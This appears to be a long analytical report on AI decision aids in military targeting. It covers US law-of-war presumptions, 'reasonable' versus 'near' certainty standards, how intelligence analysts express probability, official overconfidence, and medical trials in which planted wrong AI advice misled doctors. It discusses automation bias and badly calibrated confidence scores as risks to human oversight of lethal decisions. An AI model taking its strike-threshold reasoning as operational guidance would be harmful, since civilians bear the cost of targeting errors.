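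The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and the Pentagon long resisted a presumption of civilian status. The original 2015 version of its Law of War Manual said that customary law contains no such presumption, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Another of the institute's posts quotes a warning in the earlier Manual that a presumption could encourage defenders to stop separating fighters from civilians.

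The Pentagon changed its position in July 2023 and now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless "the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. Its revised Law of War Manual also has a new subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

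Lawyers disagree about how large and how good this change was. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls it a well-meant mistake that could endanger both groups. An article on Lawfare, a site about national security law, argues that the 2016 Manual had already come close to stating the presumption. It also notes that an Army legal handbook rejects the presumption for objects and instead uses the test of whether the commander acted in good faith on the information available.

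The difficult word for a reviewer in the new text is "indicates". The presumption establishes what to do when there is no information about a vehicle, but not how strong the information has to be. Even a single detection with a score of 0.60 weakly indicates a launcher.

### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

US policy fills part of this gap with two standards. American rules of engagement have long required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. In 2013 President Obama set a higher standard for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities, requiring near certainty both that the target was present and that no civilians would be injured or killed.

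The first Trump administration's 2017 rules required only reasonable certainty that the target was present, but generally kept the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. President Biden restored the near-certainty standard for both in 2022, and the second Trump administration reportedly loosened the limits again in 2025.

The 2017 combination of standards is odd because a strike on a misidentified civilian is itself civilian harm, so anyone nearly certain that no civilian will die must also be nearly certain that the person targeted isn't a civilian. The two standards can differ only if the likely error is harmless to civilians, such as hitting an empty building, or if the estimate of civilian harm excludes the people in the target.

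Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" has an official number. If reasonable certainty meant 90%, the standard would imply that a mistaken strike is 9 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. If near certainty meant 99%, it would imply 99 times as bad. Officers could easily disagree by that much about what the words mean, since people interpret verbal probabilities very differently.

A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows that the weaker phrase may give little protection. The strike team believed a white car was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport. The strike killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Kenneth McKenzie, then the head of US Central Command, said afterwards that the standard for the strike had been reasonable certainty. That standard included no figure that investigators could check the team's judgment against.

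### Whether to set a number

A numerical threshold would make the accepted risk explicit. If a government set it at 95%, legislators could ask why a wrongful strike counts as 19 times as bad as a missed one, rather than 99 times. Reviewers on different shifts would also apply the same rule.

Auditors could then compare the rule with the results. Suppose investigators establish what happened in 100 strikes, chosen without regard to outcome, and find that 12 hit invalid targets. If every target had at least a 95% chance of being valid, and the errors were unrelated, 12 or more errors would occur less than 1% of the time. Either the probabilities were too high or the reviewers ignored the threshold. If the rule had instead required "reasonable certainty", people would argue about what the phrase means.

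Criminal law has faced a similar choice. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which taken literally means convicting only when guilt is at least 91% likely. But courts tend not to give jurors a percentage for "beyond reasonable doubt".

The main worry about a number is that people will treat it as permission to strike. Dorsey describes a precedent, the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", which the United States and some allies have used. If a strike is expected to kill fewer civilians than this value, it may go ahead without approval from a higher level. Formally, the cutoff can be a rule about who decides, but Dorsey argues that it turns proportionality, which the law requires commanders to judge case by case, into a fixed benchmark that they may rubber-stamp. Commanders can also anchor on an early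 estimate, even when new information suggests a different figure.

A threshold for target validity could fail in the same way. An analyst whose target scores 0.93, below the threshold, has a reason to run the aid again on another image, and keeping only the highest score is misleading. Reports from Gaza suggest that commanders may also lower the threshold when they want more targets.

Even an honest 0.97 settles neither proportionality nor precaution, and it may conceal how thin the evidence behind it is.

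These objections are convincing against using a confidence threshold to permit strikes, but much less so against using one to rule them out. An armed force could set a minimum confidence level below which nobody may approve a target without more evidence, and still require the full legal judgment for every target above it. The minimum could be higher where civilians are nearby or the target won't move. Some reviewers would probably still be less careful once a target had met the minimum, so auditors would need to look closely at cases just above it.

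### Which rules cover decision aids

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued 2023), is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It counts weapons that cue possible targets to an operator as semi-autonomous, so it probably covers a detector built into a drone's fire controls. But according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, it doesn't cover separate software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

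Where the directive applies, it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. An interface that clearly displays a badly calibrated confidence score, such as 0.94, might well meet this standard.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by early September 2026) and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) examined the directive's categories. The memorandum calls for reliable AI and standard testing methods but doesn't mention confidence scores or calibration. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so calibration counts as part of reliability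 only if someone makes it a requirement.

Several proposals would bring decision aids under the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from detection to strike, as a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target. They also propose readable records of the AI's reasoning, but no test of whether its stated confidence is accurate. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision aids' recommendations.

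In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. NOTUS adds that the draft applies this condition to planning attacks with AI, which would cover decision aids, but doesn't describe what that judgment would involve.

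The UN talks in Geneva have concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A decision aid with a human reviewer falls outside that description. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that an aid can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves what it recommends. A reviewer who approves strikes without judging them could therefore keep a system outside the rules, even though human judgment was the reason for leaving it out.

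Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision aids to the existing talks, start separate ones, or take no specific approach. For the existing talks, governments gave the expert group in Geneva the narrower task of working out elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons for a review conference in 2026, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to all military AI, including decision aids. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Training may be a weak remedy, since simple practice doesn't remove complacency. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing, but it sets no standard for confidence scores and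 isn't legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk civilian systems. It requires designs that help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, and instructions that state the system's accuracy. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

None of these rules requires a decision aid to show its confidence, or that confidence to be calibrated. Article 57's duty to verify targets might do so indirectly. If an armed force knows from its own tests that the aid's confidence scores are too high in towns, and doesn't tell the commander, it can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify a target there. That argument is weaker against a force that never ran the tests, unless a court decides that running them was feasible too.

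## Words, numbers and confidence levels in intelligence reports

In 1951 American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the text with him, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. About twenty experts had worked on the draft without noticing that they disagreed.

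Kent's remedy was to tie a few phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12. American agencies and NATO now have similar scales.

| Phrase | Kent, 1964 | US agencies, 2015 | NATO, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | no such phrase |
| Very likely, highly likely | no such phrase | 80–95% | over 90% |
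| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 60–90% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 10–40% |
| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | no such phrase | 5–20% | under 10% |
| Remote, almost certainly not | 2–12% | 1–5% | no such phrase |

The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts usually call ICD 203. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the NATO scale from the alliance's 2016 intelligence doctrine.

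The scales differ in ways that could matter to a coalition. An analyst who assigns a target a probability of 88% would call it "very likely" on the American scale but only "likely" on NATO's. Ho, Budescu and colleagues point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) that Kent's scale also had gaps, with no phrase for 15%, and that Kent did no systematic research on how analysts or their readers understood the phrases.

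Even a reader who knows the scale loses information. On the American scale, "very likely" covers 80% to 95%. If the threshold for approving a strike is 90%, the commander can't tell from the phrase whether the estimate meets it.

Intelligence agencies could express likelihood in percentages instead of words, and some of their leaders have wanted to. *If the Weatherman Can*, Marchio's history of such efforts in the 1970s, describes a head of the Defense Intelligence Agency who wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. But in 2015 the same agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood in its reports.

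### What readers take the words to mean

A published scale helps only if readers look at it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a judgement that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats and compared their answers with the ranges in ICD 203.

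| Format | Best figure within the official range | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 59% | 32% |
| Phrase, with the scale one click away | 64% | 39% |
| Phrase, with its range on mouse-over | 65% | 40% |
| Phrase, with its range in brackets | 82% | 66% |

Only 47% of the people with a link to the scale clicked on it, on average for two of the eight sentences. About as many people reported using the mouse-over feature, although the instructions had pointed it out. These participants had no deadline, so a reviewer with ninety seconds seems even less likely to open a legend.

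Mandel and Irwin tested whether words add anything when a forecast already gives numbers. They showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans the NATO scale and then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, half of whom might survive. The forecast gave the probability as a phrase ("likely"), as a range (60% to 90%) or as both. Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given only the phrase chose a best estimate within the official range, compared with 69% of those given the range, with or without the phrase.

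When people saw only the phrase, their median reading of both "likely" and "unlikely" was about 50%. Mandel and Irwin suggest that many people answered 50% to mean "don't know". The forecast's reference to half of the civilians may also have led people to answer 50%. But the phrase still did worse than the numbers after the researchers removed everyone who had given that answer.

Professionals also misread the phrases. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets on English terms, most from the British scale. "Remote chance", which the British scale centres on 2.5%, had a median reading of 30%. "Realistic possibility" had a median of 60%, against an intended 45%. "Likely" and "highly likely" were read close to their intended values. Reading in a second language may have caused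 some of the errors, but it is normal in a coalition.

The Dutch experiment mainly compared words with pictures. Participants saw charts linking twelve people to an insurgent group and estimated how likely each person was to be a member. Each link showed the probability as a phrase, a shade from white to black, or the thickness of a line. Nobody explained the shading or the thickness. On a measure where 1 means estimates rise exactly in step with the intended probability, words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72. Only the gap between words and thickness was statistically significant.

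When the same link appeared a second time under another letter, participants repeated their first estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Some participants (19%) did not read darker links as more probable. Targeting software could shade suspects on a map in the same way, and without a legend some reviewers might take the most lightly shaded suspects to be the most likely ones. The experiment did not test plain numbers, so it doesn't show whether any of these formats works as well as writing "85%".

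Another option is to base the scale on how its readers interpret the phrases. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian analysts how well various percentages matched each phrase, then set the boundaries between phrases where the best match changed. British analysts' interpretations agreed better with the resulting scales than with the official ones. This reduces misunderstanding, but each phrase still covers a wide range of probabilities.

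### When a probability sounds like advice

Words can also imply a recommendation that the analyst never made. "There is some chance he is a courier" and "it is doubtful that he is a courier" could both mean a 20% probability, but the first sounds like a reason to keep watching him and the second like a reason to stop.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) examined this effect in two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants. A financial adviser forecast that a share was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave it a chance of about 20% or 70% (25% and 75% in the second experiment). Participants imagined acting on the forecast and then learned what had happened to the share. In the second experiment, they rated the phrases as clearer about what to do than about the probability, though for "likely" the difference was small and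 could have been due to chance. They rated the numbers as clearer about the probability than about what to do.

The implied advice affected how people judged the adviser. After a pessimistic forecast, an adviser who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility if the share rose, and gained more if it fell, than one who had given a number. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of the adviser depended on whether the implied recommendation succeeded, and the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no further effect on them. Reviewers might judge a decision aid similarly, trusting it after a run of successful strikes whether or not its 0.80 judgements are right 80% of the time.

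Collins and Mandel conclude that experts should give forecasts as numbers and make recommendations separately, with reasons. This may help less in targeting than it seems to. They found that for high probabilities, advisers were about as credible with words as with numbers, and both formats implied a recommendation to buy. Most proposals that reach a reviewer probably have high scores, so replacing "very likely hostile" with "0.94" may still leave the reviewer thinking that the software recommends a strike. Targeting software also usually presents the object as a proposed target, which is itself a recommendation.

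### Whether numbers create an illusion of rigour

The standard objection to percentages is that they make a guess look like a measurement. A 2007 US intelligence estimate explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". If the objection is right, a commander who reads "80%" will be too ready to act and too slow to ask for more information.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser reported what they believe was the first direct test of the objection. They recruited 407 national security officials, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. Each participant saw all the probabilities either as phrases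 or as percentages, then rated their support for acting and for waiting to get more information on seven-point scales.

Percentages made the public less willing to act than phrases did, by an average of 0.45 points. The effect was larger among 199 officials who read only one version of the hostage rescue. Their average support for the mission was 5.33 with phrases and 4.52 with percentages, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with phrases and 4.11 with percentages. A second group of 208 officials read all three scenarios, and percentages lowered their overall support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance. The drop was 0.08 points for the drone strike, the scenario closest to a reviewer's job.

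The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mostly from one scenario about hostages. The evidence against the objection is broader. Friedman and colleagues found no scenario in which percentages consistently increased support for acting. Percentages also did not make people more enthusiastic about good prospects or less interested in further information.

They leave open why numbers had this effect. The phrases and the numbers may have conveyed different odds. In the hostage story, "likely" became 65% and "unlikely" became 35%, but Wintle's participants, on average, took "likely" to mean about 74% and "unlikely" to mean somewhere between 22% and 29%. Readers of the phrases may therefore have thought that the hostages were more likely to be in the compound, and civilians less likely to be hurt, than readers of the percentages did. If so, the numbers made readers more cautious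 by correcting overly optimistic estimates.

Numbers also let readers combine probabilities. In the story, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the compound and an 80% chance of getting them out alive if they were, so the mission had a 52% chance of success. A reader who sees only "likely" and "very likely" will probably not conclude that the odds are about even.

The test is a limited guide to how people would read AI scores. Both versions of the hostage story stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and their information incomplete, and this warning may have prevented the illusion that the experiment was designed to detect. The percentages were also round numbers from people. A computer's score of 0.94, given without such a warning, could well seem more rigorous than an analyst's "65 percent".

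The second experiment gave the sceptics some support. The same 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half used percentages and half used seven phrases. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted all the answers to the same seven levels. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and for the public the gap was 11%. Other ways of converting the phrases reduced the officials' gap to as little as 6%.

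The people using percentages did worse because they gave more extreme answers. Someone who is fairly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas the same person choosing among phrases may settle for "very likely". The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap. Among those with better than median scores, performance did not differ significantly between the two formats.

These results are consistent if people who make estimates and people who read them need different help. Readers are better off with a number, but those making the estimate also need feedback and training, because a number fully exposes any overconfidence. In a targeting cell, a reviewer may do both, reading the machine's figure and then giving their own.

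### Likelihood and analytic confidence

An intelligence report can state both the likelihood of a judgment and the analytic confidence behind it, meaning the strength of the evidence. ODNI's *ICD 203* forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" could easily merge them and conclude that an attack is nearly certain.

The distinction between confidence and likelihood is hard to keep in mind because, in everyday English, to be confident of something is to think it very likely. The agencies' definitions don't help much, because they combine the number of sources, their quality, gaps in knowledge and the risk of deception into a single rating of low, moderate or high. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which preceded the invasion, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing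 its weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate did not explain its confidence language. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that "high confidence" could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed.

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single rating with three questions:

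- How reliable is the available evidence, as opposed to the assumptions the analyst started with?
- How far could reasonable people disagree about the probability?
- How much could the estimate change with further work in the time available?

The 2011 intelligence on Osama bin Laden's whereabouts shows why the separate answers matter. President Obama asked his advisers for the probability that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. When Obama asked why their estimates differed so much, Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after a run of successes, while he remembered how circumstantial evidence had misled the agency about Iraq.

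Both estimates drew on much the same evidence, so the president could not treat them as independent confirmations. Multiplying the odds, 19 to 1 and 3 to 2, would give a probability of nearly 97%, higher than either adviser's estimate. An average of about 78% is more sensible but hides the useful fact that the advisers disagreed about how far to trust this kind of evidence. The president learned that only by asking for numbers and then for reasons. If both men had said "likely", as NATO's scale almost allows, he would have seen no disagreement to ask about.

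The third question determined the timing. When officials first brought the case to Obama in the autumn of 2010, he told them to look for other ways to find out who lived in the compound. By the spring the evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but officials had run out of ways to learn more, and each further week increased the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance and leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed.

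In 2007 President Bush had faced the reverse situation. Analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a nuclear reactor with a military purpose. But they could not find the other parts of a weapons programme, and Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, told Bush he had only low confidence that one existed. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more. Bush decided not to strike, and Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

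In strict decision theory, the reliability of the evidence behind a probability makes no difference to a choice that has to be made now, but it can make a large difference to whether to wait. Suppose two vehicles each have an 80% chance of being launchers, and a strike requires a probability of at least 95%. For the first, another drone pass has a three-in-four chance of raising the probability to 98% and a one-in-four chance of lowering it to 26%. For the second, every available sensor has already contributed, so no more evidence will arrive. The commander should send the drone to the first vehicle, but a display that showed only "0.80" for both would omit the information needed to make that choice.

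Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use this information. They gave 223 officials at the US National War College three scenarios, including a drone strike on a man who might be a senior terrorist. Officials saw one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart, and a sentence describing the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the chance that the estimate would change. All of these affected their answers, although the effect of the evidence's reliability on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance.

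The officials also combined the answers sensibly. They were keen to wait if more work could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts disagreed (5.32 and 5.19 on the seven-point scale). If more work was unlikely to help, they still wanted to wait when the analysts disagreed (5.01), but much less when the analysts agreed (4.31). The scenarios were short and written, with no time pressure, but the officials had no special instructions, which suggests that the three questions are not too abstract for a busy reader.

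### How often analysts and officials are right

Reviewers compare a machine's score with their own sense of how sure they are, so the accuracy of that sense matters. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of this. It covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who made 63,130 estimates during courses at four defence colleges. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

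The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 58% of the time, and those they gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but 68% of the officials would have had a better Brier score by answering 50% to every question. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident. The officials were also overconfident when they used phrases instead of numbers, since statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

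They also leaned towards believing whatever claim they were asked to judge. Friedman asked half of a group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. A reviewer who sees "Is this a launcher?" on a targeting screen is in the same position. Friedman advises spreading the probability over several explanations, which here would mean asking how likely the object is to be a launcher, a truck or something else.

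Results from Canada were very different. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of a government intelligence office and found that the analysts were underconfident. Events they thought probable happened more often than they had said, and events they thought improbable happened less often. Smaller American studies, which Friedman reviews, fall in between. In 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons, analysts started out overconfident and improved over the years. In 99 forecasts on various subjects, analysts were too confident in some areas and too cautious in others.

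Several differences could explain the gap between the Canadian analysts and the officials. The analysts were specialists writing about their own region, and could usually choose what to forecast and how to word it. The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting on whatever subjects the survey covered. People tend to look overconfident on hard questions, because they are wrong more often but don't lower their certainty enough.

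Friedman suggests that the organisation's procedures may also have overcorrected the analysts' natural overconfidence and made them too cautious. Barnes had spent eight years persuading his Canadian unit to put numbers next to its phrases, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted the numbers at first, then got used to them and paid more attention to their estimates because of them. An analyst who expects colleagues to question a 9 out of 10 has a good reason to write 8. None of the studies separates these causes, so they do not show that procedure alone makes overconfident people cautious.

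A strike reviewer, like the analysts, has evidence to look at and may know the area well, but often has to answer someone else's question immediately, as the officials did. Friedman describes the survey answers as a measure of intuition, and argues that people making tactical decisions under time pressure have to rely on it. If reviewers' intuitions are anything like the officials', a commander who feels 95% sure has little reason to treat that feeling as a 95% probability.

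This kind of overconfidence is partly correctable. Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 of the officials a text that took about two minutes to read. It showed how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Those who read it averaged a Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen it (lower is better). Always answering 50% would still have scored better, at 0.25. The officials improved mainly by becoming less certain in general. They took the survey straight after reading the text, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

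### What carries over to a machine's score

The findings on how people read probabilities probably apply to machine scores with little change. Reviewers should see a number where they make the decision, without having to open a legend. Verbal phrases are risky when people pass a target from one desk to the next. If a detector gives an object 0.81 and an analyst reports this as "very likely", the next officer could reasonably take it to mean 0.90. A language model that writes "likely" in a summary creates the same problem.

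The distinction between likelihood and analytic confidence also applies to AI decision aids, but an officer who has learned ICD 203 may read "confidence: 0.94" to mean that the evidence is strong. A clearer display would label the number as the probability that the target is valid, if tests support that reading. It would separately show the evidence behind the number and whether another look could change it.

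The remedies for bad estimates differ more. Engineers can correct an overconfident detector with a formula, provided they have enough confirmed cases, and the correction applies to every copy at once. An analyst needs training and feedback, and may forget the lessons of both. But the president could ask Morell why he had said 60%, and learned something from the answer about the evidence and the people who trusted it. A detector gives no such explanation for its 0.60 unless its designers have built one in, and an explanation that software generates afterwards may not describe how the detector reached the number.

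Reviewers are also less likely to see disagreement between machines than between people. Two experienced advisers looked at the same compound and gave probabilities 35 points apart, which showed the president that the case depended on judgment. But two screens running the same model on the same image will both show 0.94. To give reviewers a similar warning, an armed force would have to run models trained on different data, or have an analyst estimate the probability before seeing the score, and then show the reviewer both figures.

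## Trials of AI advice with doctors

Medical researchers can directly test whether doctors catch a machine's errors by mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how often doctors follow the wrong advice. A person reviewing targets has much the same task as these doctors. In some trials, the advice came with a percentage, as it might on a targeting screen.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic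 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

That gap is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. No group worked without AI, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice, but not with no advice. It also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it, though the course wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores.

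### Wrong advice and experienced readers

An earlier experiment found the same weakness in radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

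*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of AI advice that was closer to a targeting display. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training to be specialists) read 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" in percent and a sentence interpreting it. For half of the readings, the researchers made the percentage wrong, usually by about 40 points.

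The table gives the share of correct answers in both experiments. The answer was a BI-RADS grade for the mammograms and the next step for the patient, such as a biopsy, for the written cases.

| Experiment | Readers | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
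| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Residents in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it can't fully explain the results, since senior residents resisted wrong advice far better than very experienced radiologists did. The difference may be that the residents read findings already described in words, so anyone who knew the field could see that the description of a cancer didn't fit a low percentage, while the radiologists had to interpret the image themselves. If this explanation is right, a reviewer can most easily overrule a score when something else on the screen plainly contradicts it, and will struggle when the only other evidence is a blurred shape. However, the experiment with residents had only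 ten at each level and used cases written by ChatGPT.

The junior residents had some doubts about the AI's wrong percentages but often acted on them anyway. They rated their confidence in these figures at a median of 3 out of 5, while the senior residents gave them 1. When the AI understated the risk of a cancer, the junior residents chose the right next step 48% of the time, down from 92% with a correct figure.

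Wrong advice can also change what a doctor looks at. The AuntMinnie trade press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI wrongly indicated that some mammograms showed no cancer. The radiologists spent less time looking at the cancers, and their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. A reviewer who searches only where the aid draws a box could similarly overlook a family elsewhere in the image.

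Experimenters plant errors much more often than a good aid makes them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read tissue samples with the help of a real AI. Its prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and pathologists did harm by adopting the wrong prediction in 12 of those 120 (10%). They did much better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, but the study defined harm strictly, and real errors may be easier to spot than planted ones. A big reason the total was so low is that the AI was rarely wrong. If it had been wrong in 30% of readings, the same rate of harmful adoption would have produced about 158 cases.

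### A percentage beside the advice

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw no probabilities. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output as one way to protect against automation bias. The trials that have displayed probabilities only weakly support the idea.

In an American experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong for two of the eight. The experimenters chose the displayed confidence at random, from 65% to 94%, and it had no clear effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnoses. When the advice was wrong, the physicians reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. Because the confidence was random, it gave no information about whether the advice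 was right, and physicians did no worse by ignoring it. The experiment shows that displaying a percentage doesn't by itself protect people from wrong advice, but it didn't test a score that was higher when the advice was right.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 American clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with a real AI that was right 81% of the time. When its confidence score was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. Scores of 90% or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time. This suggests that people treat a low score as a warning.

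The paper also reports that high scores made the clinicians less accurate, but this claim probably rests on a mistake in its table. The table lists a drop of 1.5 points for high scores as statistically significant (p = 0.020) and a drop of 8.7 points for low scores as not significant (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the estimate for high scores would have to be about 30 times as precise as the one for low scores, yet the two estimates are almost equally precise for trust, agreement and time. If the two p-values were swapped, the results are consistent, and the significant drop belongs to the images with low scores, which were probably harder. Either way, the study couldn't separate the effect of a score from the difficulty of the image, because the experimenters didn't assign the scores at random.

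An uncertainty score can warn people only about the errors it marks as uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts an AI's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications. For half of those 30, the researchers had deliberately picked errors with low uncertainty scores, so some of the experts were following a reassuring score rather than ignoring a warning. Five people are too few to show how often experts in general would agree with wrong classifications.

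Displaying uncertainty can make people trust an AI more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The display may have directed their attention to the right places, or it may have made them less careful. Which of these happened can't be told from trust and speed alone, so a military buyer should ask how many errors the reviewers caught.

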